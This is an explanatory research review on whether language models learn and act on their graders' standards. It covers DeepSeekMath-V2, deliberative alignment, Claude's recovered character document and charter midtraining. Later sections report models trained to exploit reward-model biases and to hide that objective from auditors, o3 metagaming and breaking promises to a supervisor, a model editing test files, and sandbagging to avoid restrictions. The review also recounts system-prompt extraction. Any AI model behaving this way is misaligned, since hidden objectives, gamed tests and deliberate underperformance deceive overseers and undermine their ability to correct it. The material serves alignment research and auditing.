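### Whether the model uses the recovered standard

GRPO's implicit step scores exist only during a training update, but an observer can compute log-ratios from saved weights after training ends. A deployed model does not compute these log-ratios itself, because they require the reference model's token probabilities as well as its own.

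The token-level theory offers a different argument for evaluation in use. It treats a model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities, as estimates of future reward. Raising a token's logit makes that token more likely, so on this view every language model evaluates its options whenever it writes.

That makes the test too easy to pass. The two-choice actor's θ is also a logit that determines its choice, but the actor contains no information about what either choice leads to. Changing θ changes one preference, whereas changing a bishop's value in the chess program changes its moves in many different positions. Evidence of evaluation in a language model would likewise have to identify an internal quantity that shifts many different choices in the way a changed standard would.

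Razin and colleagues found a case in which the standard can be recovered from a model that cannot produce outputs meeting it. They trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on pairs of routes through networks of points. The preferred route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start. On new networks, the log-ratio was higher for the correct route 99.3% of the time, making it slightly more accurate than an explicit reward model. Yet the language model wrote no correct routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

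Under the formula, a reward difference of 1 with β = 0.5 requires training to make a correct route only about 7.4 times as likely relative to an incorrect one. If the correct route's probability rises from one in a trillion to 7.4 in a trillion, an observer can easily detect the change, but the model will almost never write that route. Software with both models and a list of candidate routes could still use the log-ratio to select the correct one.

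## Models trained to state and apply their grader's standard

The standard in Razin and colleagues' route-finding model was useful only to an outside observer. Some developers try to give the actor fuller use of the standard by training it to do the grader's job as well as its own, or to remember the text of the grader's rules. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds written criteria like these in the training of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though developers often document them only in part.

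Training a model to state and apply its grader's standard could produce three separate abilities: reciting the standard, judging an answer by it when asked, and acting on its own judgement when nobody has asked for one. A model could have the first two without the third. If it can recite the standard, the standard can be recovered as plain text, but the model uses it for evaluation only when its judgement changes what it does.

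### A verifier for proofs

A program can check the final answer to a calculation, but many proofs have no final answer, and flawed reasoning can lead to a correct answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained a language model, the verifier, to grade whole proofs. Under its rubric, a complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap scores 0.

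They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. For each proof, the verifier describes any errors it finds and then gives a score. If the output has the right format, the reward is

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier could still earn the full reward by correctly giving a flawed proof 0 while describing an error that wasn't there. Mathematicians therefore scored the verifier's written criticisms too, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict those scores. It checks whether the described errors exist and whether they justify the proof's score. The team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an imaginary error could reduce the reward to zero.

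On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. This suggests that the earlier verifier had given some correct scores for bad reasons. But the quality figures came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had trained on the meta-verifier's marks, so the figures may overstate the improvement.

### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

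The verifier then supplied the reward for training a prover, a model that writes proofs. The prover could repair a proof when given outside feedback on its errors. But when Shao and colleagues asked it to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

They therefore had the prover follow each proof with an assessment in the verifier's format, and changed the reward to

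0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × quality of the written assessment

The verifier supplies the proof score, and meta-verification supplies the quality of the assessment. If the quality is 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
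| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A better proof earns the most, but for any given proof, an accurate assessment earns more than an inaccurate one. A false claim of correctness would usually earn even less than the table shows, because its written assessment would also score badly.

The effect on hard problems is larger than the weight of 0.24 suggests. The team trained with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all four proofs in a group fail and only one response admits it, that response gets the same advantage as a single correct proof among four would. On problems it cannot solve at all, the prover therefore trains entirely on assessing its failures accurately.

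The prover learns to agree with the verifier, which may be wrong. If the verifier passes a flawed proof, a prover that reports the flaw and scores the proof 0 earns a reward of 0.76, while one that claims the proof is perfect earns 1. If the verifier consistently missed a certain kind of flaw, the prover's self-assessments would therefore come to miss it too.

### One network in both roles

Each training round began with the verifier, and the prover then started from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the verifier started from a checkpoint that could both write and grade proofs. The released prover can also do both, so its users receive something close to the source of its training reward, which developers usually don't release.

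The model also took over much of the marking of its own training data. As the proofs improved, people needed more time to find the remaining errors. The software ran the verifier many times on each proof and used further runs to check whether each reported error was real. A proof received the lowest score if enough confirmed criticisms supported that score, and 1 if no confirmed error turned up. The software discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human marking entirely. In quality checks, the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but by then the mathematicians' standard reached the model only through networks trained on their earlier marks.

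The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an earlier DeepSeek model whose own votes served as feedback on open-ended questions. On RewardBench, a test of judging ability, it scored 87.0 with single judgements and 89.6 with a vote among six judgements. DeepSeekMath-V2 adds a reward for judging its own work in detail. Sareen and colleagues' models learned only to answer "Yes" or "No" about a solution, which is enough to weight a vote but doesn't identify what needs repair, as a written criticism does.

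### What self-checking adds during use

On hard problems, the prover often identifies its proof as incomplete but runs out of space to fix it. The software then returns the proof and its assessment to the prover and prompts it for a better version, allowing up to eight attempts and stopping early if the prover gives its proof a perfect score. Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), with 32 separate runs per problem. The average quality of the final proofs rose substantially as they allowed more attempts.

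Extra attempts also use extra computation, so this result does not isolate the value of self-assessment. A second comparison comes closer by selecting, for each problem, the proof with the highest self-score from the 32 runs. The selected proofs were much better than average, and since all 32 already existed, the improvement came from the prover's scores. However, the verifier graded these proofs, and the prover had been trained to agree with the verifier.

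For the hardest contest problems, the team used a larger search. The model wrote 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each. The software kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight assessments, preferring those that reported errors. The model wrote a new proof from each pair. This continued for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. One network did all the writing and checking, and mathematicians marked the best proofs:

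| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores were high enough for gold medals. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90. The proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model typically identified real errors in its own proofs. This is strong evidence that the model can judge proofs by the standard. The experiments do not include a prover trained without the self-assessment reward, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed beyond a good verifier and heavy computation.

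There is much less evidence about whether the model can recite the standard or act on it unprompted. The proof-writing prompt includes the entire rubric, instructs the model to look for errors and fix them, and warns it not to pass off a wrong proof as correct. The model therefore doesn't need to remember the rubric or decide to check its work. But the rubric is only a few sentences long and doesn't specify which omissions are minor. The model must have learned that from marked proofs, so the standard is partly in the prompt and partly in the weights. Researchers could test for unprompted evaluation by giving the model only the problem and seeing whether it still abandons proofs that it would mark down.

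*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines self-verification with an external proof checker. The model writes solutions in ordinary language and filters them by self-verification. An agent then uses the remaining solutions to guide a formal proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. A solution counts only if a strict checking program accepts the formal proof, so an error in self-verification can waste effort but cannot get a wrong proof accepted.

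### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the text of its safety rules. OpenAI used it for the o-series, models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The training works as follows:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The software puts the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. The model then writes its reasoning and an answer, referring to the rules.
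3. A reward model that can read the rules filters out poor examples.
4. The software deletes the rules from the prompts, and OpenAI trains the model to write the same reasoning and answers without them.
5. Reinforcement learning continues the training, with rewards from the same reward model, which still has the rules.

The fourth step moves the rules into the weights. The training examples refer to rules that the prompt no longer contains, so the model has to learn the rules to reproduce the reasoning. OpenAI contrasts this with Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which written principles help label the training data but are never given to the trained model.

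The reward model, like the critics that could see a hidden state, has information that the actor lacks. The actor can learn the safety rules, though, because the rules for a given kind of request stay the same between attempts, unlike a hidden state. If OpenAI later changed a rule, the actor would keep recalling the old version until OpenAI retrained it or put the new version in the prompt.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar method to a model that judges which of two responses is better. During training, a teacher version of the model receives an expert's rubric for the request, while the judge has to propose its own. Each request has its own expert rubric, so the judge has to learn to construct suitable criteria rather than memorize one fixed set.

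In OpenAI's main example of the trained behaviour, a user asks o1 in a coded message how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website. The model decodes the message, writes "Let's check the policy", recalls that it must not help with illicit behaviour, and refuses. The user had not mentioned any policy, so the model recited part of the standard and judged the request by it without being asked. DeepSeekMath-V2's prompts never tested for this behaviour.

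The written judgement may not have caused the refusal, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* compares such reasoning to the reflections that a history teacher made students write about their homework. The teacher graded the reflections, so the students described careful research when they had used Wikipedia. A model could likewise learn to write the expected reasoning while something else determines its answer. OpenAI's method reduces this risk by selecting for good reasoning during fine-tuning but not during reinforcement learning. Astral Codex Ten also notes that current models think less well without written reasoning, so the writing does contribute to their thinking. Altering the recalled rule partway through the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed would be a more direct test.

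OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more attempts to trick it into harmful answers than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests. Those models differ from o1 in many ways besides safety training, so ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to measure their effect, are better evidence of what deliberative alignment contributes. According to the paper's introduction, reprinted in *LLMs之o3*, training on the reasoning examples gave the model a strong tendency to consider the rules, and reinforcement learning then refined its safety reasoning. The model therefore did not have to learn the rules from scratch through the grader's feedback.

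### How far the rules carry beyond training

OpenAI also found that the models generalized strongly to safety situations unlike those in training. The blogger Zvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, points out that the test attacks were designed for models that do not reason about their rules, and expects new ones to target the reasoning. Zvi also distinguishes knowing the rules from following them as the developer intended. The model helps write and judge its own training examples, so an early misunderstanding could become entrenched. The human checks outside the training loop would catch only errors that people can recognise.

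*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examined deliberative alignment with seven teacher models and six student models. The students learned the safety reasoning but still showed unsafe behaviour, which the paper traces to their base models. When answers showing this behaviour were ranked lower during use, attacks succeeded less often, and the benefit persisted after reinforcement learning.

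*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that training models to cite long, explicit safety codes made them less helpful and did not consistently make them safer. Training them on simple codes combined with worked cases made their behaviour more robust in new situations, probably because cases show how to apply a rule when its wording leaves that unclear.

### The character document recovered from Claude Opus 4.5

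Some models can reproduce a training text almost word for word. In late 2025, Richard Weiss was trying to extract the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the model's output sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". Willison (2025) reports in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Weiss eventually obtained a document of about 14,000 tokens describing Claude's core values.

Models often invent such text, but Weiss generated one response ten times and found no differences except a missing parenthesis. This would be very unlikely if the model were inventing the text under normal random sampling. Even if it gave each token a probability of 99.9%, it would only repeat a 1,000-token passage exactly about 37% of the time. Repetition is weaker evidence if the user's settings remove the randomness, because an invented passage would also repeat.

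Anthropic's confirmation is therefore more important. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* reports that Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, said the output was "based on a real document" used to train the model. The document was not in the system prompt, so the model must have reproduced it from its weights.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a full version, which it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and lists several Claude models among its authors. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens. The published text is much longer than the recovered one, so it cannot confirm the recovered wording line by line.

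According to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), Anthropic uses the constitution both to create training examples and to rank responses. If the earlier document was used the same way, Weiss recovered a grader's written standard without a reference model or any knowledge of the reward. The text alone would not be enough to determine exactly how the grader applied it, because two graders with the same passage about honesty could rank a tactful answer and a blunt one differently.

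Weiss's discovery is evidence only that the model could recite the document in response to unusual prompts, not that Claude judges answers by it or acts on it. The constitution puts more weight on conduct than on recitation. In a passage quoted in TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness*, Anthropic writes that it is "less interested in Claude’s ethical theorizing" than in Claude's ability to be ethical in a specific situation.

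### A charter that models endorse but do not follow

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a memorised text predicts behaviour. Midtraining is further training of a base model on documents before it learns to act as an assistant. In the main experiment, the documents described models that assign ships to trade routes. One group of models trained on documents about a seven-rule Charter that ranks fairness above profit, and the other on documents about maximising profit by choosing the cheapest ship. Both groups then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two policies always picked the same ship.

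The researchers then gave the models tasks where the policies conflicted. They also repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite policy:

| Midtraining documents | Later examples | Choices that match the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All fit both policies | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All fit both policies | 92% |
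| Profit | 2% favour the Charter | 46% |

These figures are for GLM-4.5-Air after 190 million tokens of midtraining. The effect of so few examples is less surprising given that only those examples distinguish the policies. When 2% of examples favour profit, always choosing the cheapest ship fits every example, while following the Charter fits only 98%. The CoinRun agents also changed considerably when researchers moved the coin in 2% of levels.

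In interviews, the two Charter models answered questions on the rules about equally well and said at similar rates that they preferred following rules to making a profit. One of them followed the standard in only 13% of the conflicting tasks, but an interviewer could easily have concluded that both had adopted it. The interviews tested knowledge and endorsement of the rules more than the ability to apply them to a particular ship.

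The model trained with the 2% of contrary examples followed the Charter much less often as the Charter's choice became more expensive, while the model trained without them hardly responded to price. The contrary examples seem to have made the model weigh the Charter against price rather than disregard it.

In another test by Baines and colleagues, the later examples all favoured the Charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. Models learned those five with or without the Charter documents. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate from 19% to 53% and a smaller Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The benefit shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing models following them. Much of the benefit therefore depended on those demonstrations.

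The researchers caution that their setting is artificial and may not represent what leading companies do. Their results suggest that a written standard works well when later training demonstrates every rule and nothing contradicts the standard. Deliberative alignment comes closer to those conditions than most of these experiments do, because its examples show the model applying the rules and its grader rewards answers that follow them.

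In a final experiment, Baines and colleagues replaced the later examples with GRPO on tasks where both policies earned the same reward. They used a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model that did not write out its reasoning. Midtraining on the Charter had raised the share of Charter choices by 34 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning, but raised it by only 8 points with GRPO. A version that did write out its reasoning often used the Charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting phrases it had read only in the midtraining documents, and then chose the more profitable ship anyway. During GRPO training, the cheapest ship had also always satisfied the Charter, so a model could earn the full reward by quoting the rules and then choosing by price.

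## A language model trained to exploit its reward model

The Gemma models that quoted the Charter and then chose the more profitable ship knew a standard but did not follow it. A model could also use what it knows about its grader to get high scores, even if the grader's preferences are foolish. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained to do this. They started from Claude 3.5 Haiku and gave it the hidden objective of exploiting supposed flaws in reward models.

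### How the researchers built the model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) set out the training stages in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, which repeats the experiment on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. (A model organism is a model that researchers build with a known flaw, so that they can test ways of finding it.)

1. The model trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which described 52 biases in reward models. Reward models supposedly gave recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it made no sense, and marked down health advice that suggested seeing a doctor.
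2. The model learned to act on most of these biases. Marks and colleagues first had it imitate answers written under a special system prompt, then used reinforcement learning. They held out five biases, which the model had read about but never practised.
3. Adversarial training taught the model to hide its objective from people who asked about it.

Hiding the objective was also consistent with the documents, because one of the 52 biases they described was to give a very low score to any answer admitting that flawed training might have affected a model's behaviour.

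The replication used the same documents but replaced the second stage with DPO. For each prompt, Llama wrote four answers under instructions to maximize its reward model score and two without them. A language model counted the biases that each answer exploited, and DPO trained Llama to prefer the two answers with the highest counts to the two with the lowest. The training covered 46 biases and again held out five.

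### Biases that training never rewarded

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) reports that the original model increasingly exploited the held-out biases as well as the trained ones. One held-out bias favoured telling users to call 911 when the subject was law. When asked for top law schools, the model listed five and then changed the subject. Of 50 continuations from that point, 42% mentioned calling 911 and another 56% encouraged the user to vote, which was one of the trained biases.

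Training had never rewarded the advice about 911, so the model must have drawn on the documents. Practice at exploiting other biases had apparently taught it to exploit any bias the documents attributed to reward models.

In the replication, training with DPO increased exploitation of the held-out biases, but training the model to imitate the high-reward answers reduced it below its level after the first stage. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples in which the answer could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't. A model that imitated those answers would learn to ignore the bias. DPO would not discourage the bias, because neither of the two answers it compares in such an example exploited it.

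The spread alone does not prove that the model was aiming for a reward model's approval, since the documents might have made all 52 behaviours seem normal for a chatbot. A further test used preferences that were not in the documents. The model read several news articles, one of which attributed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, either to a reward model or to a person, such as a mathematician. It then answered a question about a different article. During training, the Haiku model's tendency to favour the reward model's preferences over people's grew by 11 percentage points. Llama showed only a small increase, within the margin of error. This is modest evidence that the Haiku model had learned to respond to reward models in particular.

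### How auditors found the objective

Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them how it had been trained. Three teams found the objective. The fourth failed; it could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

Language models have since played the same game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the software ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings. The most useful tools were a search of the training data and interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activations.

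Conversation can reveal information about reward model biases if it takes the model out of its usual role. Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message, or continue a third-person text about why "the assistant" behaved strangely. The first method revealed such information in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. In the replication, both methods worked before adversarial training but almost never afterwards.

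Lindsey and colleagues examined the original model with a tool that breaks a network's activations into features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. One feature responded to the fictional study and its biases. It was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, but in only one of the same 100 prompts without that format. That prompt was a request for a poem, and one of the biases concerned poems.

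The researchers then suppressed this and related features:

| Behaviour | Rewarded in training? | Normal model | Features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a rhyme about the poem it has just written | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Mentions calling 911 after listing law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Encourages voting after listing law schools | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Names the best ingredient for a soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

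The same few features influenced several unrelated choices. They are the closest thing so far in a language model to the chess program's value for a bishop, although the researchers only weakened them and did not make them represent different preferences. In the chocolate answer, features for ordinary cooking ingredients also raised the probability of "chocolate" directly, and more strongly than the bias features did. Training had therefore produced a simple habit as well as the more general strategy.

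### Holding a standard and aiming at a judge

After training, the Haiku model kept exploiting the biases although no reward model was scoring its answers. Its weights contained a description of an evaluator, and that description affected its choices. Having such a description is different from holding the evaluator's standard. A model that holds a standard of honesty ranks honest answers higher, whereas one that aims for its grader's approval does so only while it predicts that the grader will reward honesty.

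Both models behave identically in training if the grader does reward honesty and the second model knows it. More training of the same kind cannot separate them, but changing the situation can:

| Change | Model that holds the standard | Model that aims at the grader's approval |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that the grader now rewards something else | Behaves as before | Adopts the new preference |
| It learns of a flaw in the grader | Ignores the flaw | Exploits the flaw |
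| It becomes convinced that nobody is grading | Behaves as before | Loses its reason to behave as before |

The first test is hard to run because a capable model may disbelieve a claim in its prompt about the grader, or recognize the claim as a test (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A model that cares only about users might also follow a grader's new preference because it infers that users share it.

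Their solution is to train two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how a model responds. The measure is

grader gap = rate of style *f* when the grader wants *f* and users do not − rate of style *f* when users want *f* and the grader does not

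A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, a tendency Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking requires a model to represent its grader, so earning high reward is not enough.

They checked the measure on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which they had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model slightly favoring the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

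They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. It had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Its average grader gap for one style choice was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the first model had learned something broader than that.

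### What a deliberately built example leaves open

Marks and colleagues' experiment shows that a language model can have such an objective, but gives little indication of how often one arises by accident. They trained the model on documents that listed its evaluator's preferences and then trained it to use those preferences, neither of which a developer would normally do.

The auditors' success may not carry over to other models either. *AuditBench*, a 2026 collection of models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, indicates that models trained on invented documents are easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that the more often a model's written reasoning mentioned its planted bias, the more often an auditor found the bias through conversation alone (a correlation of 0.79). Anthropic adds that its team used the auditing game both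 to develop and to test its investigator, so the 13% and 42% figures may be unrepresentative.

### Reasoning about graders after ordinary training

Evidence from models not built for the purpose comes mainly from OpenAI's o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines o3 during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the task's scenario, for example about what a hidden test will check.

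Metagaming became more common over this training, both in safety tests and in difficult engineering tasks. In safety tests, the share of answers in which the model said that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase, because in a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Metagaming also increased in more recent training runs at OpenAI.

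A model can reason about a grader without obeying it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests obedience with a prompt that asks for one kind of number, odd or even, and includes a stray field indicating that the other kind earns a reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the field more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3. The model also increasingly followed fields named "score" or "grade", but not fields named "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to the field's meaning and not merely to an obvious hint. It still sometimes followed the field when the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning if it did.

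The contrastive test gives stronger evidence because it changes the model's beliefs and measures the effect on its actions. Højmark and colleagues applied it to four o3 checkpoints from the same training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average grader gap grew, while gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

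| What the model had learned from the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards completing tasks, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants completed tasks | 24% | 9% |

Documents about a dishonest grader did not make the late checkpoint much more dishonest, because its rate before it read any documents was already close to the 87%. Documents about an honest grader changed its behavior far more. They made the model keep its promise even though, according to those documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model valued honesty.

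This result comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues looked for other explanations of the growing gap, including better recall of the documents by later checkpoints, and found none that accounted for it.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports of related signs in two Claude models from other training runs, some of them visible only in the models' internal activations. A monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training, and suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The Fable result is more informative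 because it shows that the representation helped the model earn reward.

Safety training had mixed effects on o3:

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misaligned actions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. The improvement on falsified records was large, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model came to act honestly for the intended reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, reviewers could confirm metagaming in only about 0.03% of the model's turns.

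None of these tests shows whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. In the discussion of the number test, one participant argued that a model protecting a longer-term aim would not reveal itself with such an obvious trick. Another replied that the model might correctly expect no serious consequences from being caught, and that o3's long, hard-to-follow reasoning about what its testers wanted could support almost any interpretation.

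## Whether a system without its evaluator still has a goal

People debating what o3 wanted assume that a trained network has an aim, whether or not its behaviour reveals it. Some researchers doubt this. Others accept that networks can have goals but deny that reward is normally one of them. Some philosophers tie wanting to a kind of learning that no longer happens in a released model. The systems described above can help test these views.

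### Goal realism and its critics

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are more fundamental than behaviour. They describe a common picture behind this view, in which a network has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains, so changing the contents would immediately redirect the engine. They argue instead for goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many rules of thumb for particular situations and that people may then describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal.

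Belrose and Pope criticize an argument that training seems likely to produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims later. The argument, which the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had discussed in a report, is that many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, while only fairly specific ones would lead it to earn high reward honestly. Belrose and Pope object that similar counting would predict that networks never generalize. Almost every function that fits 992 four-digit addition problems gets most other sums wrong, yet a network trained on those problems could solve new ones. Counting goals might still be legitimate if goals came first and explained behaviour, so they also argue against that view of goals.

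They first argue that a fully separate goal slot is inefficient, because the network would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal, and because training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

Even an explicit internal objective may not be the goal of the whole system. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital program in which a language model proposes plans for operations, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the program picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The chosen plan depends on what the language model tends to propose as well as on the classifier. If the model proposes an enormous number of plans, they expect the program to pick one that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than an elaborate plot to prevent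 lawsuits.

PPO-MCTS has a similar structure and supports their point, because its text depended on the actor's probabilities as well as on the critic.

Belrose and Pope's last argument is about a frog that snaps at both flies and small black dots. Where most such dots are flies, we can say equally well that it aims at flies or that it aims at small black dots. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection, because selection could not favour one aim over the other. They follow another philosopher, Alex Rosenberg, in concluding that the frog has no perfectly precise aim to discover.

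The coin and the wall in CoinRun pose the same puzzle, but there the researchers could test the competing descriptions. They moved the coin and then made the wall permeable, and "moves right past hazards" fitted the results best. Reductionists can accept this, since they treat a goal as a pattern of behaviour that can include untested situations. One of Belrose and Pope's reassurances is that training only has to produce good behaviour in the situations a system is likely to encounter. The CoinRun result weakens that reassurance, because the actor had behaved well in every kind of level its trainers used.

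### Replies to the reductionists

Carlsmith replied in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that AI models have goals in a fairly strong sense if they reason about explicit goals as strategically as people do. When people buy a flight to New York, for example, they have in mind both the goal of going there and how the flight will achieve it, and the goal helps explain the purchase. Carlsmith agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a weak sense.

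Another participant, Matthew Barnett, argued that developers will deliberately build systems with goals in the ordinary sense, whether or not goal realism is true. Belrose answered that the post had not meant to deny that some AIs would be well described as having goals. The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether a goal can explain a system's behaviour or only summarize it.

Belrose and Pope treat behaviour as more basic mainly because, they argue, a goal cannot change without changing behaviour in some possible situation. They acknowledge that this is not conclusive. A similar argument would make the weights more basic still, because a frozen network's action probabilities for a given input cannot change unless its weights do, so goals might be facts about the weights.

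A chess lookup table and a program that searches for the quickest mate could make identical moves in every position, so on a purely behavioural account they would have the same goal. The difference between them matters when a programmer wants to change that goal, because he or she could redirect the search by changing one scoring rule but would have to rewrite the table entry by entry.

Experiments on real networks support neither extreme. When researchers changed the activations that tracked the cheese in a maze agent, it still mostly went to the old corner, which is hard to reconcile with a simple goal slot. In the language model trained to exploit reward models, suppressing a few related features weakened several biases at once, so those biases were not fully independent habits. It would be stronger evidence against reductionism if changing those features to represent different preferences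 made the model pursue the new preferences in many situations that its training had not covered.

### Reward as a cause of behaviour

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) allows that networks may have goals, but argues that training a network on reward does not automatically make reward its goal. It defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward to completing the task when it can do only one.

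Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as those for recognizing and grasping rubbish. The robot may later learn what the button does. Turner argues that by then it will probably care about putting rubbish away, and so will have a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

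Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

Ringer also points out in *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* (2022) that the model acts first, the training software then calculates the reward, and gradient descent changes the weights. The reward is never given to the model. Ringer compares this to breeding dogs that sit on command without ever giving a dog a biscuit. The comparison is imperfect, since gradient descent adjusts one network rather than choosing among many, but it makes the CoinRun result less surprising. In the training levels, the reward favoured both "always move right" and "move towards the coin".

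The two-choice actor is the clearest example of Ringer's point, since it has no inputs through which it could receive a reward.

### Whether shared weights deliver the reward

Actors and critics often share layers, which suggests an objection to Ringer. If training the critic on rewards changes the shared weights, the actor may get all the information it needs about the reward through those weights.

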